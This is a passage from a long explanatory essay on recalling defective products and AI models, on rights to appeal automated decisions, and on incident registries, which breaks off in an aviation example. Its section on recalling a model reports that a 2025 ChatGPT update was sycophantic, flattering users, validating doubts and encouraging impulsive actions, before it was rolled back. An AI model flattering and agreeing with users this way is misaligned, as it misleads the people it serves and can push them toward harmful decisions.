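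The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required makers of certain high-risk devices to track each one to the patient and to report recalls, and it gave the FDA power to order recalls. Legislators included the tracking requirement because a House committee was concerned that makers could not trace critical devices to patients. Congress passed the Act in November 1990, a month before Shiley began its search, and the search's failure showed that the committee was right. The detailed procedures came years later. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Authority* (1996) set out the procedure for ordered recalls, and its *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* (1997) set out the procedure for reports.

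### The seven steps

Detecting defects depends heavily on the maker. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) counts 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and makers found the problem themselves in 96 percent of them. Makers must now report deaths and serious injuries, partly because of the Dalkon Shield. Its maker, Robins, had no such duty and knew about the danger before most of its customers did. Some companies still fail to report problems. According to ProPublica, Philips received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines before it began a recall and did not pass them on to the FDA. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a warming blanket had burned patients and that its maker had never reported the burns. The company began a recall in December 2024.

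For the health hazard evaluation, a committee of FDA scientists considers whether the product has already hurt anyone, how serious and how likely further harm is, and which groups face the greatest risk. The Dalkon Shield shows why someone other than the maker should do this evaluation. The company's own figures made the device look better than it was, and the worst danger fell on the minority of users who became pregnant. The criteria fit this case only loosely, though. The rule also mentions pets and livestock, so its drafters had every product that the FDA regulates in mind.

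The FDA then puts the recall in one of three classes. Class I means the product has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers products unlikely to cause harm. (The classes for devices themselves run the other way, with Class III the riskiest.) The agency needed some way to separate deadly products from those with trivial faults, such as a wrong expiry date on the package, which is GAO's example of Class III. Neither the Dalkon Shield nor the heart valve explains this scale very well. The FDA issued its recall policy in June 1978, before any American had received the valve.

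Notice means a letter to everyone who received the product directly, and these recipients must warn their own customers where appropriate. The letter should identify the product by lot or serial number, explain the hazard and give the recipient an easy way to reply. It should contain no "irrelevant qualifications" or promotional material. That clause might mean companies had been hiding warnings in sales talk, much as Ford did in 1966 when it wrote to owners about a smoother ride. The company must also report a Class I or II recall to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it, with the name and address of everyone it supplied.

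The heart valve is a much better explanation for the tracking rule, which took effect in 1993. The maker of a tracked device must report its patients' locations within 10 working days of an FDA request. It must also audit its tracking data every six months for the first three years and once a year after that, evidently because registration cards alone had not been enough to keep track of patients.

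The company next corrects or removes the product. Correcting a device means repairing, adjusting, relabeling or inspecting it where it is, while removing it means taking it somewhere else. If a company refuses to act, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can ask for a hearing, after which the FDA can expand the order into a recall.

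The power to order a recall has two limits that the car law lacks. An order cannot require a company to take a device back from an individual patient. It also cannot cover devices in hospitals if removing them would be riskier than leaving them, unless an equivalent is available immediately. The valve illustrates the reason for these limits, since replacing it meant open-heart surgery and at least 50,000 people worldwide still had one in 1990.

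To issue the order, the FDA must also find a "reasonable probability" of serious harm, which Part 810 defines as more likely than not. Fewer than one in a hundred Björk-Shiley valves had a reported fracture by 1990, so an FDA official who applied the test to each valve separately could never have ordered a recall. Presumably the test applies to the product as a whole. The FDA has used the power four times, most recently in 1992. The threat of an order may be enough to make companies act, and GAO does find that they almost always act before one is issued. But the Philips case suggests that a company can take a very long time to do so.

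Effectiveness checks establish whether recipients got the notice and acted on it. In a voluntary recall, the company may contact all recipients (Level A), more than 10 percent (Level B), 10 percent (Level C), 2 percent (Level D) or none (Level E). In an ordered recall, it must check all of them. The levels date from 1978, too early to be a response to Shiley's search, but after the Corvair recall of 1971 had shown how many people ignore a recall letter.

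Termination is the FDA's written decision that the company has made all reasonable efforts to carry out the recall. It guards against companies that announce a recall and then don't follow through, though no single scandal seems to have prompted the rule. The FDA aims to decide within three months of a company finishing its work, but it was late 73.9 percent of the time from 2020 to 2024, according to CEPR, a Washington research group that cites the GAO's report. *FDA lacks capacity to manage device recalls*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that FDA staff often cannot read companies' status reports or track how many patients have received a warning.

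### Recalled devices that stay in use

In 2016 Abbott announced a Class I recall of MitraClip, a small clip that holds together the flaps of a leaky heart valve. In some operations, the surgeon could not separate the clip from its delivery tube. Abbott revised the instructions and required training but left the clips on the market, and doctors kept implanting them. KFF Health News' *The FDA Calls Them ‘Recalls,’ Yet the Targeted Medical Devices Often Remain* reports three rounds of MitraClip recalls, none of which removed the device.

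The third recall, in September 2022, followed a rise in clips that failed to lock. Abbott traced part of the problem to a change in a material and started making new lots, but told doctors they could use up the old stock. Six days later, a locked clip opened and a patient died. Abbott reported no evidence that the device caused the death. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MitraClip and TriClip Delivery System(s)* (2022) lists the recall under the less serious Class II, and the recall was still open in July 2026.

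Like MitraClip's, 164 of the 338 Class I recalls from 2019 to 2023 were corrections. A correction can be the right choice, since many MitraClip patients had no other treatment and the FDA judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Corrections are harder to defend when they keep failing. A heart pump made by the Swedish company Getinge had eight Class I recalls in about eight months, all corrections. In May 2024, after almost 3,000 reports of problems in a year, the FDA advised hospitals to switch to alternatives if they could.

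Tracing is also still slow. The American College of Cardiology's *Cardiovascular Device Safety Can't End at Implantation* (2026) describes a patient whose implanted defibrillator keeps firing and who arrives at an emergency department 1,000 miles from the hospital that implanted it. Staff may struggle to identify the model. Since 2013 the FDA has required makers to give devices a unique identifier, but this helps only if hospitals record it and pass it on with the patient. A national network set up in 2016 to watch for device problems had begun active surveillance of only two devices by 2024, neither of them for the heart.

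In 1998 GAO had already found that FDA inspectors reviewed manufacturers' written tracking procedures without checking whether the data were accurate. FDA had also done nothing to ensure that tracking continued after a manufacturer closed or merged. Vitek's bankruptcy was one of the two cases that had shown why tracking was necessary, so even a well-documented failure may not lead to a rule that covers all of it.

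The FDA has tried to give notice of recalls sooner. According to 24x7, it began sending early alerts about some potentially high-risk recalls in November 2024 and expanded the programme in September 2025.

### What recalls of AI devices show

Medical devices that use AI go through the same system, so their recalls leave a public record. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 such devices against the FDA's recall database and linked 60 of them to 182 recall events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 events. Companies began 79 of the recalls, or 43 percent, within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate reported for similar devices in general.

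The 43 percent is the share of recall events that occurred in a device's first year, not the share of AI devices that failed in that year. The study counts each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single device can have many. About 97 percent of the devices had no recall in their first year. Many devices were new to the market and had not had time for a late recall, which raises the share of early ones. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it could not confirm the study's numbers.

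Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Both results fit the idea that companies are discovering faults after the sale that a trial would have found earlier. But neither proves that a trial would have prevented the recalls, because devices without reported validation may differ in other ways. Public companies made about half the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest pressure from investors as a reason, but larger firms may also have more units in use, which gives more chances to find a fault.

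In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues examined the causes of 162 recalls among 878 AI devices, all of which had reached the market by showing that they were equivalent to an existing product. Software design caused 42 percent of the recalls, compared with 7 percent for all devices that took this route. Companies were still investigating another 23 percent, and device design caused 8 percent.

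The category "software design" could cover a faulty menu or a model that misses tumours, and the database doesn't distinguish between them. The categories come mostly from the makers' analyses. Chen and colleagues add that the public data contain little information about how an algorithm's performance changes over time. A device that slowly becomes less accurate might never appear in the figures, because a recall can happen only after somebody notices a problem.

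Neither study measures how often general-purpose models fail. Both start from the FDA's list of authorised AI devices, which excludes general chatbots even if millions of people ask them about their symptoms. A wrong measurement from a cleared device is plainly a defect because the device has a stated use, but a chatbot's developer makes no comparable promise about most of its uses. Developers also often change their models without calling the change a recall, so a count of recalls would miss most corrections to a chatbot. Lee and colleagues had to leave out even medical software updates that weren't labelled as recalls.

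### Patches, rollbacks and the machine that cannot start

Software companies rarely use the word recall. They issue a *patch*, which changes a program already on the user's machine, or perform a *rollback*, which replaces the running version with an earlier one. Both are much faster than a recall letter. A patch can reach millions of computers in an hour, even if the patch itself is faulty.

CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon program runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it watches for attacks. It receives frequent small files that specify what to look for. One part of the program expected 21 pieces of information from such a file, but another part supplied only 20. Earlier files had never used the missing piece, but the new one did, so the program tried to read memory it should not have, and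 Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computers that were off during that time were safe. But Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million had already crashed, and most of these could not receive the correction. Falcon loads early in start-up, so an affected machine restarted, read the bad file and crashed again before it could download anything. Someone had to start most of these computers in a special mode and delete the file. On many encrypted machines, they first had to type in a 48-digit recovery key. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. After ten days, about 99 percent of the machines running Falcon were back online.

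CrowdStrike detected the fault quickly and issued the right correction, but the correction had to be delivered through the computers that the fault had broken. A recall needs a way to deliver the fix that still works after the product has failed. The later changes closely match this failure. CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages, so that a bad one would stop a few machines before it reached the rest. Microsoft built a recovery feature for Windows that lets a computer that repeatedly fails to start load a small separate system, connect to the internet and fetch a repair. Someone who found that feature twenty years from now could work out roughly what had happened.

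### What it means to recall a model

For a hosted model, a recall is technically simple. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

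OpenAI needed no effectiveness checks because nobody could keep the old version. The company carried out every step of the recall itself, and no outside body evaluated the hazard or classified the recall. A rollback does not retract a model's past answers, and OpenAI gave notice only through public posts. A user who had stopped taking a medicine on the model's advice therefore got no letter saying that the advice came from a defective version.

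Detection was the weakest step. OpenAI said in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's standard tests looked good, users in a trial seemed to like the update, and no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model, and later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, a rule that shows the earlier failure about as clearly as the 1966 notice clause did.

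Withdrawing a product can also hurt people who depend on it, a problem the FDA's rules recognise for implants. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost something they relied on, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Inconvenience to chatbot users is far less serious than the risk to a heart patient, but a hospital or bank that has built its work around one version of a model could face real danger if that version were suddenly withdrawn.

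The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone beyond rollback and ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete such data and models too.

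These orders imply that deleting the data alone was not enough, because a company could keep the model it had trained on that data, and with it most of the benefit. The orders address how a company obtained its data, so the FTC did not have to show that the models gave dangerous answers. They bind only the companies they name. A regulator can confirm that a company has stopped using a model, but confirming that no copy remains is much harder.

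The European Union's AI Act has the closest thing to a recall law for AI. If a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, believes or has reason to believe that a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. The duty covers violations a company should have recognised, which makes it close to the one Mondale wanted for cars but did not get. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so the duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. National authorities can also require that a system be corrected, withdrawn or recalled, normally within 15 working days at most.

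Under the EU AI Act, withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching new customers. Recalling it means getting it back from organisations that already have it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A 2019 EU regulation on product checks had defined recall only as the return of a product. The AI Act added the other two options, presumably because customers don't normally return software to its maker.

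The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that does not comply. The Act's definition of recall refers to AI systems and does not explain what recalling a model would involve. This is fairly obvious for a hosted model, but if people have downloaded the model, the Commission could order a recall that the provider has no means of carrying out.

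### Why downloaded weights cannot come back

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and its holder can run it on a computer with no internet connection. The developer has no channel for sending a patch or a stop command. A developer could build such a channel into the software that runs the model, but holders can run the same weights with other software. Ending the licence makes further use unlawful in some cases, but it doesn't disable the copy.

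People also change their copies of a model by retraining it for their own purposes, compressing it to fit a smaller machine or merging it with another model. The defect may survive all these changes. A website can recognise an exact copy from its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but altering a single number in the file produces a different code. Vitek's jaw implants posed a mild version of this problem. The company sold them in pairs that surgeons could split between two patients, so the FDA could not work out how many people had one.

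The success of a recall depends as much on whether people want the defect fixed as on the technology. Most owners of a car with bad brakes respond when the repair is free, because they want working brakes. Many holders of an open-weight model would likewise replace it if it gave wrong medical doses. But if the defect is that the model helps people make a weapon, the most dangerous holders are the ones who want that help, and they will ignore the notice. If 100,000 people had copies and 99 percent deleted them, 1,000 people would still have the model, and any of them could publish it again.

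A notice is therefore most useful for accidental faults. A developer can put a warning on the model's download page and offer a corrected version. Some developers make people register before downloading, which produces a list of first recipients like the one carmakers have had to keep since 1974. The list misses anyone who gets a copy from one of those recipients. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate.

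Delisting removes a model from the sites where people find it. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher, David Thiel, reported that a public dataset used to train image generators contained links to child sexual abuse images. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on one of those generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, unless the models had safety measures. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, without giving a reason. Other users soon posted copies there. Delisting probably reduces casual use, especially if several sites act together, but Runway removed its copy after nearly two years of downloads.

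Limits at hosting services can do more, because many people pay a cloud company to run an open-weight model instead of downloading it. That company can refuse to offer a defective version or switch its customers to a corrected one. In late 2025 Google took its open-weight model Gemma off AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a rape accusation against her. Developers could still reach Gemma by other routes, and downloaded copies kept working. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so a handful of hosts could block or correct much of their use if they all agreed to act. Hosts have less control over small models, which people can run on their own laptops.

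## Appeal rights: contesting a decision

Withdrawing a faulty model leaves its past decisions in place. Someone it denied a loan last month still needs a way to challenge the denial. A complete appeal right has six parts: notice of the decision, the reasons for it, access to the data behind it, a reviewer with the power to change it, a deadline, and a remedy for the harm. Few existing appeal rights have all six. US credit law illustrates what the parts are for, because Congress added them one at a time.

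### Credit files and credit refusals

By the late 1960s, American credit bureaus held files on more than 100 million people. Lenders, insurers and employers bought reports and often promised the bureau not to show them to the person they described. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the bill that became the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, complained that some files mixed up people with similar names or contained gossip. Someone could lose a job because of a stranger's unpaid bill without ever learning that the file existed.

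Under the 1970 Act, a company that turned someone down because of a report had to tell them so and name the bureau. The bureau then had to disclose the substance of the file on request. If the person disputed an entry, the bureau had to reinvestigate within "a reasonable period of time" and delete whatever it could no longer verify. It also had to send the correction, on request, to companies that had recently received the old report. Correcting only the bureau's copy would not have helped someone whose prospective employer already had the false one. In 1996 Congress replaced the "reasonable period" with 30 days in most cases.

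A person could now find out which bureau had supplied the report, but not why the lender had refused credit. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 because lenders were refusing credit to women or demanding a husband's signature. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion and other grounds, and required lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Having to state reasons makes it harder for a lender to hide discrimination. The Senate committee also expected reasons to help applicants correct any wrong information the lender had used. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender must tell applicants more than that they failed to reach a qualifying score. That rule is decades older than modern machine learning, but it applies to lenders that use complex models.

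Neither law requires the lender to reconsider. The bureau can correct the file but has no power over the loan, so a person with a corrected file has to apply again. Disputes also depend on people checking their files. In a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check theirs, and 26 percent found at least one error that could matter. Bureaus changed a report for 21 percent of the participants after disputes, and about 5 percent then moved into a better credit risk category. The participants had expert help, so the study is a better measure of errors in files than of how often ordinary people get them fixed.

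### A hearing before the money stops

A person who loses welfare payments may have nothing to live on during an appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way the city ended their benefits. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug addiction treatment, though he said he did not use drugs. The city let recipients object in writing beforehand but held a proper hearing only after it had stopped paying.

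The US Supreme Court ruled five to three that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Before payments stopped, recipients had to receive notice with reasons and a chance to appear in person, present evidence and question witnesses against them. The person deciding had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to explain the result. The Court found written objections inadequate, partly because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case.

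Justice Hugo Black objected that a government unable to stop payments quickly would become slower to grant them. The Court later limited the ruling in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), holding that disability benefits could stop before a full hearing. It set out three things to weigh: what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Estimating the risk of error requires some idea of how often decisions are wrong, but governments have since run automated systems on a large scale without knowing how often those systems' decisions were wrong.

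### Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant an online questionnaire and gave them ten days to answer. Many of these people had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts. If they did not reply, the system classified the case as fraud. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but those who first learned of the finding when the state took their tax refund had already missed the deadline.

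The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. The computer had made 40,195 of them without staff, and 85 percent were wrong. Staff had been involved in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 fraud findings were false. The state ended fully automated findings in 2015, finished its review in 2017, refunded about $21 million and lowered the penalties. Victims who wanted damages had to wait for a 2022 ruling by the Michigan Supreme Court, and a $20 million settlement received final approval in 2024.

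Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, sent debt notices to people who had received welfare. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while claiming benefits, so the scheme would bill them for benefits they were entitled to. To contest the debt, people had to produce payslips that were often years old. The department could have demanded the records from employers but left that work to the recipients.

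In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A federal judge later found that it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million. There is no precise error rate, since some of these people may have owed something. The government refunded the money, and class actions led to A$112 million in compensation and a 2025 agreement for another A$475 million. After a royal commission reported in 2023, Australia replaced its administrative appeals tribunal and restored a council that monitors how well such appeals work.

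The Dutch childcare benefits case lasted longer, and an algorithm was only part of the cause. The tax authority could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small error, such as a missing signature. From 2013 a risk model helped choose which applications officials should inspect, and it gave people without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials did not learn why the model had selected a case. Parents who objected could wait years, and some received files with whole pages blacked out.

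Dutch parents could take their cases to independent judges, but the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. The national ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. The authorities stopped using the model, added a hardship clause to the benefits law and set up a public register of government algorithms. No overall error rate exists. The harshest part of the system was a legal rule that people applied as written.

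### Few people appeal, and many who do succeed

All three governments allowed appeals, but the systems ran for years. Figures from US health insurance help explain how this can happen. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half the people in Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled Americans. Insurers often require prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment, and some use AI to review the requests.

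Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the denials. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The apparent fall from earlier figures may not be real, because the 2025 figure covers only those insurers and only non-urgent requests. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so we cannot calculate an appeal rate for 2025.

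What can we infer about the denials that nobody appealed? Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *s* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were also wrong. If we treat every successful appeal as an error and every failed one as a correct denial, the share of all denials that were wrong is:

e = a × s + (1 − a) × u

With the 2024 figures, the share of denials that were wrong is about 0.093 + 0.885*u*, where *u* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The appeals data are therefore consistent with any error rate from about 9 percent, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98 percent, if every one was wrong.

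Insurers and patients can both misuse such numbers. An insurer might cite the 88.5 percent of denials that nobody appealed as a sign that patients accept them. Patients who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 alleged that a prediction tool used by its subsidiary naviHealth had a 90 percent error rate, based on how often appeals succeeded. That rate would be right only if unappealed denials were wrong just as often, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

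A low appeal rate is weak evidence of accuracy because it also depends on whether people receive the notice, understand it, have the time and energy to respond, and expect to win. Suppose one system is wrong 10 percent of the time and half its victims appeal, while another is wrong 60 percent of the time and one in twelve of its victims appeals. If nobody else appeals, both systems have a 5 percent appeal rate.

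Care after a hospital stay provides a real example. The US health department's inspector general examined denials from June 2024, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares the results:

| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% |
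| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% |

Nursing facility denials had the lowest appeal rate of the three, but that does not mean they were the most accurate. NaviHealth handled half of all the nursing facility requests, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials that were appealed. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

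A successful appeal doesn't prove the first decision was careless. The first request may have lacked a document, or the insurer may have given in to avoid the next stage, where an independent reviewer hears the case and a loss hurts the plan's public quality rating. Either way, the initial denial delayed this kind of care by five to six days on average.

### Rights against automated decisions in December 2026

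Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies can make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law allows it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. An EU directive contained a similar rule in 1995, long before any of the three scandals, so the rule is not evidence of any of them.

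The word "solely" in Article 22 left an obvious loophole. A credit agency could say it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision, while the bank could say it did not know how the agency calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

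In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might help, but a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see.

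The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives no right to have the decision reviewed or changed.

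It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the July 2026 amendment did not postpone have applied since 2 August, and Article 86 appears to be one of them. But the amending regulation on EUR-Lex delays until December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. The amendment also delays the duty to tell people that such a system is involved in a decision about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty as having a grace period. For now, people may therefore have a right to an explanation but not be told that they have reason to ask for one.

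The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons for decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account, and to say whether they used automation. Except on small platforms, users then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot rely on software alone to answer. If the complaint fails, the user can go to a certified outside body, which should normally decide within 90 days. The user pays little or nothing, but the platform does not have to accept the result.

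In the United States, Colorado has come closest to a general appeal right against AI decisions. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

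The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and some other services. A company must tell people that it uses such a tool. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to get more information. The person can ask for "meaningful human review" and can correct false data, but not a score or prediction. The company must keep records for three years, and these may include the tool's version number. That would help an investigator identify which version a lender used when it refused a loan, though the Act does not require anyone to keep a working copy.

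The review right has some large limits. A company has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the Act sets no deadline for it. Health insurers are largely exempt, so a Medicare Advantage patient could not use the right to challenge a denial of care. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, and the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new work and expected the work to require less than half of one full-time employee.

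The attorney general published an interim draft in October and must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least a year between the final rules and the duty to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

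California's rules start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they require businesses, with some exceptions, to let people either opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn them. But the rules apply only when a tool substantially replaces human judgement, so they will not cover many systems that Colorado's rules do.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | Digital Services Act | Colorado, from January 2027 |
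|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | From December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Access to data | Yes | No | Facts behind the decision | Yes, with correction of errors |
| Reviewer | A human, for fully automated decisions | None | The platform, then an outside body | A human, if commercially reasonable |
| Deadline for review | Usually one month to respond | None | Normally 90 days for the outside body | None in the Act |
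| Remedy | Regulator or court, including damages | Complaint to an authority | Reversal, but outside rulings don't bind | Reconsideration; only the attorney general enforces |

### Do human reviewers just agree with the machine?

A right to human review gives little protection if the reviewer accepts whatever the computer produced. In Michigan, 44 percent of fraud findings were wrong even when staff had taken part. In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make a flawed system look safer than it is.

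An appeal reviewer has some advantages over an official who checks a stream of results, because the person appealing can point to a specific mistake and supply evidence the system never had, such as a payslip. The Medicare figures show that reviewers inside an organisation often reverse its first decisions, but they do not separate decisions made with AI from the rest.

The reviewer's incentives probably matter as well. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and the federal insurance marketplace have no automatic outside review. In 2025, insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the marketplace. KFF notes that the inspector general has suggested automatic outside review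 may explain some of the difference by making insurers review appeals more carefully. The programmes differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Under Colorado's definition of meaningful review, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". A company could easily claim to meet the last condition, and an outsider would struggle to check. Contestability's comment on the draft rules, *Making review rights usable*, therefore proposes that companies record what their reviewers considered. It also calls for reasons specific to each decision, because an applicant who learns only which categories of data a tool used will not know what to dispute.

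### Do appeals leave the system unchanged?

Robodebt is the best evidence that an appeal can correct one decision without changing the system that made it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, but did not. The lower level's decisions were private and did not bind the department in other cases, so it kept sending notices for more than two and a half years. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little reason to rule on the scheme.

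The Medicare figures also fit this objection. Insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials every year from 2019 to 2024, so years of successful appeals did not bring that rate down. An organisation that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to reverse the decisions people appeal than to improve its first decisions.

But a single case can change a whole system if it produces a public ruling. Deanna Amato's lawsuit led to the 2019 court order against Robodebt, and one refused loan led to the SCHUFA judgment, which applies to credit scoring across the EU. Regulators can also use the results of appeals to decide what to investigate. Michigan eventually re-examined every fraud finding from the period, including those that nobody had appealed. A rule could require such a review whenever reversals pass a set level. The review still wouldn't help people harmed by a system they never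 used, who may have no decision to appeal. Correcting one lender's decisions also wouldn't correct the same model's errors at other lenders.

This works only if someone collects the results. The HHS OIG report recommended that the agency running Medicare collect data on individual requests and fix the problems in first reviews that were causing so many reversals. The agency did not say whether it agreed with the recommendation on first reviews. Colorado's attorney general will have to report enforcement actions every year, but the Act does not require companies to publish how many decisions their reviewers changed.

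## Incident registries: recording failures so that patterns show

An incident registry collects results from many cases. For a report to be useful, somebody has to detect a failure, decide whether it meets the threshold for reporting, and file the report. Somebody then has to investigate the failure, pool the report with others like it, and persuade people to change what they do. Reporting can break down at any of these six steps, and many rules in the older registries each seem designed to fix one particular breakdown.

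### Aviation: a warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. The plane hit a ridge in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same ridge. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning those at TWA.

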